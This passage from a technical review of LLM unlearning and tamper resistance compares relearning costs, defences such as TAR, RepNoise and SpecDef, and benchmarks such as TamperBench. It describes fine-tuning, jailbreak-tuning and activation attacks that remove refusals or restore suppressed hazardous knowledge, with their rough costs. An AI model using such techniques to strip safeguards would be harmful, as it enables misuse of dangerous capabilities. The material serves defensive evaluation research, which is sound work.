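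RMU's relearning ratio is therefore 0.67, 0.33 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model serves as the reference. RMU compares well at 0.67 partly because the document filter missed some medical text, so that filtered model takes less training to teach. Deleting whole Wikipedia articles gave a stricter reference in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, probably because those articles mostly keep to one topic.

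A developer could make the ratio look better by choosing a filter that lets through text it should remove. The token-removal model is the best reference of the three because it was trained on the least medical text.

The ratio also changes with scale. Rathi and Radford report that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover, and that this share fell faster for RMU than for any kind of filtering. If the trend continues, a ratio measured on a small model will overstate how well RMU protects a large one.

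### Ten thousand steps at rental prices

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest relearning tests on hazardous biology. They fine-tuned their models on two passes through the papers in the WMDP biology forget set, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs changed all the weights, and the other two trained only a small set of added weights.

The filtered models still showed substantial resistance when the attack ended. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training methods, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

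Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Rental prices vary, but each attack would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, or about $340 at $10. The next table also applies the $4 rate to the Wikipedia experiments, assuming that cost rises in proportion to computation. The computation includes training on the non-biology half of the fine-tuning text.

| | RMU, Wikipedia | Strict filter, Wikipedia | O'Brien and colleagues |
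|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 254 million | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Steps | 50 | 350 | 10,000 |
| Tokens on the subject | 13 million | 92 million | 305 million |
| Computation (operations) | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Illustrative chip rental | $0.43 | $3 | $136 |

The sevenfold difference between RMU and strict filtering amounts to less than $3 in computing costs at this scale. A model ten times as large as those of O'Brien and colleagues would cost roughly ten times as much to attack with the same text, or about $1,400. The relearning ratio shows how much knowledge remains after unlearning, but even at a ratio of 1, relearning can cost very little money.

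O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they suggest that collecting comparable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require experts.

That estimate may be too high for existing research papers like the ones they used, because much of the WMDP budget presumably paid for writing and reviewing questions, which an attacker does not need. The argument is stronger for detailed and truly dangerous material, which is harder to find and hard for a non-expert to tell from errors. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to how well it works.

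The 10,000 steps are also not a lower bound. Rosati and colleagues attacked the strongly filtered model too, and its score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 40.8% to 61.8% in about 126 steps. They trained on WMDP questions instead of papers, so some of the gain may come from practice with the test rather than usable knowledge of biology. But a developer who had promised the model would stay below 60% for 10,000 steps would have been wrong by a factor of about 80.

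Rosati and colleagues report 23 steps for RMU and 126 for the filtered model. Dividing the two gives 0.18, but this is not another relearning ratio, because the RMU model was a version of Llama, which had much more training than the filtered model and different data.

### Paying for a higher relearning cost

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves exactly like one never exposed to the knowledge is equally hard to teach. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical "oracle" on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the difference between their outputs was close to zero.

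When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the bilingual model and the oracle on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, even though the two had seemed almost identical beforehand. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the oracle's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. A developer therefore cannot infer the cost of relearning from a model's behaviour, however many questions the test contains.

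This result suggested a way to make relearning slower. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into a new one with random weights. The new model reproduced the suppressed behaviour without acquiring the hidden skill, and it was much slower to relearn that skill. However, it also reproduced the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, RMU had already damaged addition and subtraction, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning than one distilled from a better teacher.

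Distilling into random weights means training a whole model again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ_suppressed holds the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, and β sets the size of the noise. The main control is α, which runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). Distillation then repairs the model until it regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the skills to keep. More damage made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

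To place a method between the two extremes, Lee and colleagues used

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is each model's performance on the forgotten skill after the attack. A value of 0 means no improvement on ordinary unlearning, and 1 means equality with data filtering. This measure fixes the attacker's budget and compares the damage, whereas the relearning ratio fixes the damage and compares budgets. The relearning ratio is easier to convert into money, but the robustness score still works when no attack reaches the recovery level.

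UNDO's clearest advantage over filtering is that it avoids most of the labelling. It saves only a modest amount of computation. A method that needs 60% as much computation as retraining is little help to a developer who cannot afford to retrain a frontier model, unless the developer was going to distil the model anyway.

The results were also weaker on a realistic hazard. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method (α = 0.25, no noise) to Gemma 2 2B and tested it with seven attacks on WMDP knowledge. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a full repair would work as well for virology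 as it did for Korean, which is much easier to separate from the rest of the training data.

### What kind of text brings knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have trouble finding hazardous text, but this difficulty protects a model only if it lacks the hazardous knowledge. If the knowledge is merely suppressed, harmless text may be enough to restore it, and attackers could get that text with almost no effort. Results on BLUR, an earlier benchmark, suggested that such text works better the closer its topic is to the forgotten material.

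Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute that training on related topics recovers more forgotten knowledge than training on unrelated ones. The texts in BLUR differ in length, so one pass through each gave some topics more updates than others. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and counted the best result, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. Meaningless filler text restored forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as descriptions of the characters did.

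They propose that sentence structure matters more. To test this, they made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names with two sets of harmless questions. One set asked about the same authors but never for their names. The other asked for the names of different authors in the same form of words. They measured how alike two sentences s₁ and s₂ are by

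Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is the sentence's length. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

Training on the more similarly worded questions consistently brought back more names. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered no names, while a few updates on the similarly worded questions were enough to bring names back. The proposed explanation is that training on similarly worded sentences changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten ones would. Rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning greatly reduced the effect.

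As with other tests on TOFU, the result may not apply to knowledge from pretraining. Still, it means that a researcher who measures how hard relearning is using only text on the hazardous subject could miss an easier attack.

### Can anyone prove a lower bound?

Since experiments can't establish a minimum, a proof would be valuable. Rosati and colleagues start from standard results on how many steps training needs. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and the best method that uses only gradients, the number is about

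k = √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1.

θ₀ is the starting weights, θ* the weights the attacker is heading for, and ε how close the loss has to come to its minimum. L measures how sharply the loss can curve. A sharper curve forces smaller steps, so multiplying L by 100 makes k about ten times larger.

Rosati and colleagues use this in a defence called SpecDef. SpecDef greatly amplifies a few of the weight matrices' strongest effects and adds layers that cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss becomes much more sharply curved. When they applied SpecDef to an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B with a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model at the five step sizes ruined it within about 20 steps, before it had relearned anything.

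The formula gives a number of steps that is enough for any bowl-shaped loss, but a particular model may need far fewer, so the formula does not prove that relearning takes many steps. Real losses are not bowl-shaped, although Rosati and colleagues give a second formula that does not assume they are. They leave out attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or distil one.

An attacker can provably undo the defence by making the model larger. If M is the largest stretching factor among the weight matrices, making the model k times larger lets the attacker reduce that factor to M^(1/k). The developer therefore has to multiply M many times over to make the attack slightly harder. In tests on a 360-million-parameter model, raising the multiplier from 100,000 to 10 million meant the attacker's model had to be 10 times the size of the defended model, up from about 4 times. At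 the higher setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

The proof covers any method that works by slowing training, provided the training data is bounded and the network's other components are well behaved. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot guarantee security, though they may prevent accidental damage to a model's safeguards. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people want published weights.

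This result does not cover methods that remove knowledge, but a different kind of bound applies to them. If the weights contain no information about a set of independent facts, as in Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, an attacker's training data has to supply those facts, whatever the step size. This bound is on access to the facts, not on computation, and it may be small. Recording the right answers to 1,000 four-choice questions takes only 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. The bound also fails for anything the model can infer from its remaining knowledge.

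### How high is high enough?

For unlearning itself, the natural goal is a relearning ratio of 1 against a reference model trained on carefully filtered data. Beyond that point, the attacker is teaching the model something new, so removing more of the old knowledge cannot make relearning harder.

Whether relearning is hard enough depends partly on who controls the weights. A company that sells fine-tuning can limit how much text each customer uses. If the Wikipedia figures applied to its model, a limit of 50 million tokens would stop a customer from fully restoring a filtered model but not one unlearned with RMU. The company can also repeat the unlearning before it hands the model back. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes this for an unlearning method called K-FADE. The developer can store K-FADE's change to the weights and easily add it again, which should suppress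 old knowledge that fine-tuning has revived, though it may not remove new facts that the customer supplied.

A developer who publishes the weights has neither option and cannot take the weights back. The cost of relearning therefore has to stay high for as long as the hazard matters, even as chips get cheaper and researchers find better attacks. If the price of an attack halved every year, one that cost $1 million today would cost about $31,000 in five years. Relearning also has to cost more than the attacker's alternatives, such as fine-tuning another published model that never underwent unlearning.

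No published method comes with a proven lower bound on the cost of relearning. A developer can honestly report only the successful attack that needed the fewest resources so far, along with the recovery level, the reference model, the text the attackers used and how much effort went into the search.

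## How is tamper resistance defined and tested?

If a model has hazardous knowledge but refuses to share it, an attacker with its weights only needs to remove the refusals, either by fine-tuning the model or by altering its activations while it runs. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, so a well-meaning user can remove them by accident. Relearning cost covers only the return of knowledge, while tamper resistance also covers the loss of refusals, however the attacker changes the weights or activations.

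### The worst result within a budget

A researcher who measures relearning cost fixes a hazard score and looks for the cheapest attack that reaches it. To measure tamper resistance, the researcher fixes what the attacker can spend and looks for the attack that does the most damage:

W(M) = max { h(a(M)) : a ∈ A, cost(a) ≤ B, u(a(M)) ≥ (1 − λ)·u(M) }

M is the released model, A is a suite of attacks and B is the attacker's budget. The hazard score h can measure knowledge or willingness to comply. General usefulness is u, and λ is the share of usefulness the model may lose in the attack. A low W(M) means high tamper resistance.

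Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues gave an early version of this definition in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model stays safe under a broad range of strong attacks by someone with limited computing power, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude attackers who could use a large fraction of the original training compute, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

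A claim of tamper resistance includes the attacker's budget and the suite of attacks tested. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such a claim to the burglary rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or a longer attempt.

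The developer also has to keep the released model useful, which the formula doesn't require. Overwriting the weights with random noise would give excellent tamper resistance, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, but the model would be useless.

### The claims for TAR and what re-testing found

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which starts with an unlearning step similar to RMU and then trains the model against simulated attacks. Each round simulates 64 steps of hostile fine-tuning, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that similar attacks achieve less. A second loss keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text roughly the same.

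The choice of loss for the simulated attacks mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error after the attack, the model's error rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then fell as usual. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word worked much better and eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent. The number after each arrow is the average over all the attacks.

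| WMDP subject | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

TAR did far better than RMU, but it lowered scores on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 points on average.

An average over attacks is also a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only one that works. If four of the 26 attacks had restored the full 70.5% in biology and the other 22 had had no effect, the average would have been about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some attacks that differed from those used in its training, including methods that train only a small set of added weights.

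Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, the earlier defence, pushes activations on harmful questions towards random noise. The version of the TAR paper they quote claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later version claims resistance to hundreds. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

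In one test of RepNoise, Qi and colleagues kept the original model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. They ran the attack five times with different random orders. They report that trying different random orders was enough to make both defences fail. Other small changes had similar effects, such as using different software for the same attack or a slightly different prompt format in the test. A real attacker can repeat an attack until it works, so a developer who tests each attack once will often overestimate the defence.

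Qi and colleagues want developers to limit their claims about such defences to the attacks they have tested thoroughly. They don't conclude that the defences are worthless, since they may still make attacks harder.

The gap between claims and re-tests extends beyond these two cases. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that papers on defences often claim resistance to hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. To their knowledge, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Part of this contrast may come from the units, because one step usually covers many examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps. But the original claim for TAR was 5,000 steps, so the difference in units does not explain TAR's gap.

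### TamperBench

Nobody could compare defences properly because each team had chosen its own attacks and scores. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence.

Two of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data. Three of these six are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with techniques from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The ninth attack disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

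An attack can fail just because the attacker picked poor settings, so Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search with 40 trials for every pair of model and attack, 7,560 trials in all. From each search, they kept the trial with the highest harmfulness score among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its starting value. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, produces the harmfulness score by rating answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

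All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74 overall and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the six harmful fine-tuning attacks had an average score between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models.

These scores were measured after an attack, so they don't show how much the attack added. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering. The score also depends partly on the model's ability. In the Llama family, the instruction-tuned models generally scored higher after the attack than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers, not because they refused less.

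The defences helped little. CRL, which extends circuit breaking, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may protect users against accidents. Against malicious attacks, it scored 0.85 on average, the same as the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model answered about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

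Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, with much the same outcome. They then tried a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful examples in the training data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82. Booster could therefore appear highly effective or ineffective depending on the strength of the attack, and a developer who reported only the result from the weaker attack would mislead people.

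### Why the usefulness limit matters

Without a limit on lost ability, the search tends to select attacks that badly damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B produced a model with a high harmfulness score, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with any request but may be too damaged to give practical help.

The 10% limit on loss of general knowledge is a judgement. Raising it to 20% increased the harmfulness scores, especially for two of the Qwen models. An attacker who wants help with one narrow task might accept a much larger loss, so the limit can exclude some usable attacks.

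The drop in accuracy is also hard to measure precisely. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so a model that answers 45% correctly has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the permitted drop is only 4.5 points. Some of the trials that passed may have exceeded the limit. For the TAR model, the permitted drop is 1.8 points, about the size of the standard error. The limit on the attacker also isn't enough by itself, because it is relative to the accuracy that remains after the defence and so excludes the damage that TAR had already done.

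### Refusal and missing knowledge

TamperBench measures whether a model can be made to comply, and Hossain and colleagues say that they did not study defences that rely on the model's ignorance. This is a serious restriction for unlearning, because a model that never learned virology might comply with every request after an attack and write fluent, specific but wrong answers. StrongREJECT could give it a high score, and MMLU-Pro wouldn't reveal the problem because it tests general knowledge. All 21 models exceeded 0.74, which shows that current refusals don't survive tampering, but not whether removed knowledge would stay removed.

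Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did test for knowledge in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions from each method, at different stages of unlearning. They added one model that Tamirisa and colleagues had published, for a total of 65. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on every model. The tampering attacks included several kinds of fine-tuning, direct changes to activations, and pruning, which deletes some of the weights.

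The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent for the best version from five of the methods.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM (another unlearning method) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

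None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. That is too little training to have taught the models much biology, so the methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its score for conversation was 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues therefore call its resistance unremarkable.

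*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) describes a newer test that tracks a model's hazardous knowledge and usefulness throughout an attack. Every 100 steps, the test multiplies the model's error rate on WMDP biology by its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score, the tamper resistance integral, is the average of this product over 500 steps. Multiplying prevents a useless model from scoring well. TAR, which had the lowest worst-case harmfulness of the defended models in TamperBench, came last of eleven models on this test, with a score of 0.145.

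TAR's average error rate on the hazard questions was 91.7%, well above the 75% expected from guessing. The model may have been giving invalid answers, which this measure counts as safe.

Averaging scores over the attack also rewards a model for failing later. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that resists for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. That is true if steps are expensive, but if 500 steps cost a few dollars, the attacker will run them all and keep the most dangerous version of the model. An undefended model, Phi-3-Mini, also ranks first, because the score rewards any model that combines good general ability with poor performance on biology. And with only 100 questions per test, the difference between the best defended Llama (0.321) and an undefended one (0.316) is too small to be meaningful.

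### What a suite of known attacks can establish

As with relearning cost, a failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Even if 7% of the settings in the search work, 40 random tries will miss them all about one time in twenty. TamperBench's 40 trials probably cover more because its search is better than random sampling, but they could still miss a working setting, and an attacker needs only one.

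This calculation applies only to attacks in the suite. Casper and colleagues list several others, including merging two models and distilling one into another, that researchers have not yet tested against tamper-resistant training with a determined attacker. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly objects to tests that use only fine-tuning, because people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort than fine-tuning takes.

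Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked on the 65 models. This suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses, so a few varied attacks might be enough to give a fair estimate of a model's tamper resistance. But the analysis covers known attacks on versions of one model, and a new attack could exploit a weakness that none of the eleven did.

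Once a suite of attacks is published, developers can train against it and still leave their models vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks, as happened with TAR. Che and colleagues guarded against this by using private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which only the authors affiliated with the institute could see. A developer's claim of tamper resistance is much stronger if outsiders have tried attacks that the developer didn't know about.

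It is also unclear how tamper resistance changes with model size. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* says its author knew of no rigorous studies of the question. Hossain and colleagues have since begun to test it, running 30 trials per attack on two larger models. Llama 3 70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 under one harmful fine-tuning attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. This gives no sign that size protects a model's refusals, but it doesn't show whether size makes removed knowledge harder to recover.

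Most developers of open-weight models publish no tampering tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tampering tests. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise finds no evidence in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test what their models can do with the safeguards removed.

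Tampering is already common, however. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### When the weights stay private

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Tamper resistance still matters for a company that keeps its weights private if customers who fine-tune its models get around its protections or someone steals the weights.

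When users can only send prompts, tampering tests matter if they predict how well prompt attacks will work. Che and colleagues compared tampering attacks with prompt attacks on their 65 unlearned models. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. It also recovered at least as much as the UK institute's private prompt attacks on 60 of the models. The tampering attacks took fewer resources to run than the leading prompt attacks, so a developer could use them as a quick and cautious check.

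The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the models are far from independent. They all come from applying only eight unlearning methods to a single original model, and a ninth method might behave differently.

The fine-tuning results are also more useful as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks than as a prediction of it. Fine-tuning raised the circuit-breaking model's score to 66%, but the best prompt attack reached only 28%, so a developer who saw the 66% would learn almost nothing about what users could do with prompts. A low score after fine-tuning would be more informative, because prompt attacks rarely did better than fine-tuning.

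Milder forms of tampering were better predictors of prompt attacks. When pruning or harmless fine-tuning recovered a lot of knowledge, prompt attacks tended to recover more too, and the relationship also held, more weakly, for the institute's private attacks. When Che and colleagues predicted the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 if all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 if some were tampering attacks, an increase from about 59% to 69% of variation explained. In a parallel experiment on refusals, with only nine models, they found no clear correlation between tampering and ordinary prompt attacks.

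The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes them harder to find directly.

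## Does reaching one target mean reaching the others?

With a few exceptions, a model that passes a quick test for one target may still fail slower tests for the others, so developers usually can't skip the slower tests. Researchers can measure four of the five targets directly on a model: a chance-level score on a hazard test, parity with a never-exposed model, difficulty of relearning, and tamper resistance. A hazard test takes one pass through a list of questions, while a search for the best tampering attack can take hundreds of training runs.

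### The targets in pairs

Each row of the table is for a model that has met one target, and the columns show whether that model must also meet the others. Parity here means scoring no higher than a never-exposed model on the tests a researcher has run.

| If a model... | Must it score at chance? | Must it match a never-exposed model? | Must it be costly to retrain? | Must it resist tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
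| scores at chance | – | No: an unlearned Llama that rose from about 25% to 60% | No: RMU | No: gradient difference |
| matches a never-exposed model | No: filtered models | – | No: the English–Korean model | No: the English–Korean model |
| is costly to retrain | No: filtered models | No: SpecDef | – | Only against fine-tuning |
| resists tampering | No: Booster | No: Booster | Only if the test measures knowledge | – |

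A chance-level score measures how a model answers direct questions, so reaching it doesn't guarantee any of the other three targets. Diamant and colleagues recovered much of the hidden biology knowledge from one of their unlearned Llama models, whereas a model that had never read about the subject would have had none to recover. RMU and gradient difference also lowered scores to near 25%, but a short attack reversed the drop.

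Parity doesn't guarantee a chance-level score either, because a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge can still use clues in the answer options. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 49% and 57% on the 405 WMDP questions that other models had answered from the options alone, and about 34% on the remaining questions. Some hazardous text probably slipped through the filters, but this gap suggests that clues account for much of the above-chance scores.

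A stricter form of parity, in which unlearning reproduces the never-exposed model's weights as well as its behaviour, would guarantee a relearning ratio of 1, because an attacker would have to teach the unlearned model as much as the reference. Researchers can only compare behaviour, though, and similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that ratio. The English–Korean model that Lee and colleagues trained behaved almost exactly like one that had never seen Korean, yet it learned Korean much faster.

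Relearning cost and tamper resistance are more closely related. As before, C(M, τ) is the cost of bringing model M to hazard score τ, and W(M) is the worst score within a budget B. If both use the same attacks, the same hazard score and the same limit on lost usefulness, then

C(M, τ) > B exactly when W(M) < τ.

If no attack costing $500 or less can bring a model to 60%, then the worst result within a $500 budget is below 60%, and vice versa. In practice, the two measurements usually cover different attacks. The filtered models resisted long fine-tuning but did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions when O'Brien and colleagues disturbed their activations. They did not improve on the fill-in-the-blank version, so the attack may have improved their test-taking more than it revealed knowledge of biology.

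The two measurements can also use different hazard scores. Booster, which protects refusals, withstood a weak attack, but the model gave detailed harmful answers after a strong one. The model therefore resisted tampering within the weak attack's budget, though it apparently kept its hazardous knowledge.

Resistance to relearning shows only that a model is below the recovery level now and hard to train above it. Rosati and colleagues measured a score of about 51% on held-out WMDP biology questions for Llama 3 8B Instruct before any unlearning. SpecDef leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so it could make this model harder to train to 60% without removing any of its knowledge.

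### Circuit breaking against filtering

Which method looks best can depend on the target. O'Brien and colleagues compared their models trained on filtered data with unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, some of which were also trained to withstand disturbed activations.

| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice hazard questions | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Fill-in-the-blank hazard questions | Filtering, slightly |
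| Prompt with 16 example questions and answers | Circuit breaking |
| Automated search for a string that draws out answers | Filtering, on average |
| Disturbed activations, multiple choice | Circuit breaking with the extra training |
| Disturbed activations, fill in the blank | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Filtering |
| Question with the answer in an attached passage | Circuit breaking |
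| Fine-tuning, then an attached passage | Neither held |

Circuit breaking does best in the first row, but it is the wrong choice for a model with published weights because even harmless fine-tuning soon undoes it. Filtering leaves much less for training to restore.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a passage that the attacker supplies, so O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting attacks that filled the prompt with examples or perturbed the model's activations, but it still failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

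### Equal scores before an attack

Circuit breaking and filtering work so differently that a reversal is not very surprising. A comparison is more informative when the models came from similar methods and had nearly the same hazard score. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report results for two such models in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, using Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test on cybersecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

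| Method | Hazard score before | Hazard score after | MMLU before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of one part of each layer until they point in a direction unrelated to the original. Xiao and colleagues' MCU and an earlier technique, CIR, are both designed to keep unlearning away from the directions in which activations vary most.

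Two of these models began at 26.0% and 25.9%, so a chance-level test could not have distinguished them. After the relearning attack, they scored 52.0% and 31.6%. The held-out set is small (at most 157 questions), but a 20-point gap is unlikely to be luck. The second model added CIR to MCU. MCU alone lowered the score after relearning only from 55.8% to 52.0%.

The model with the lowest hazard score before the attack, 20.2%, no longer had the lowest score afterwards. A developer who chose the method with the lowest initial score would have missed the one that best resisted the attack.

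Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by how training moves activations. The first few directions account for most of the variation across the forget set, and both unlearning and relearning mainly move the model along them. A simplified, linear analysis gives the share of the change in direction k that an attacker reverses:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning that works through the low-variance directions should therefore last longer, although a linear analysis can't guarantee this for a real network.

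Relearning tests can also be misleading. *Distance Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, attacked three unlearned models and one retrained without the forget set. Before the attack, the RMU model reproduced the least of the forgotten material, scoring 0.035 compared with 0.060 for the retrained model. The model unlearned with a method called FRP scored 0.062, almost the same as the retrained model. In one effective attack, the RMU model then recovered far more than the FRP model. But FRP had also lowered the model's usefulness score to 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the retrained model.

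None of the four models recovered anything with a different training rule. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) rightly treats that as a failure of the attack, not as evidence of robustness. Attacking a reference model at the same time makes such a failure easier to notice.

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has ruined its general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on eleven unlearned copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The model unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and the one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive RMU regained about 30. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so a ranking by recovery alone would have placed them above the RMU models.

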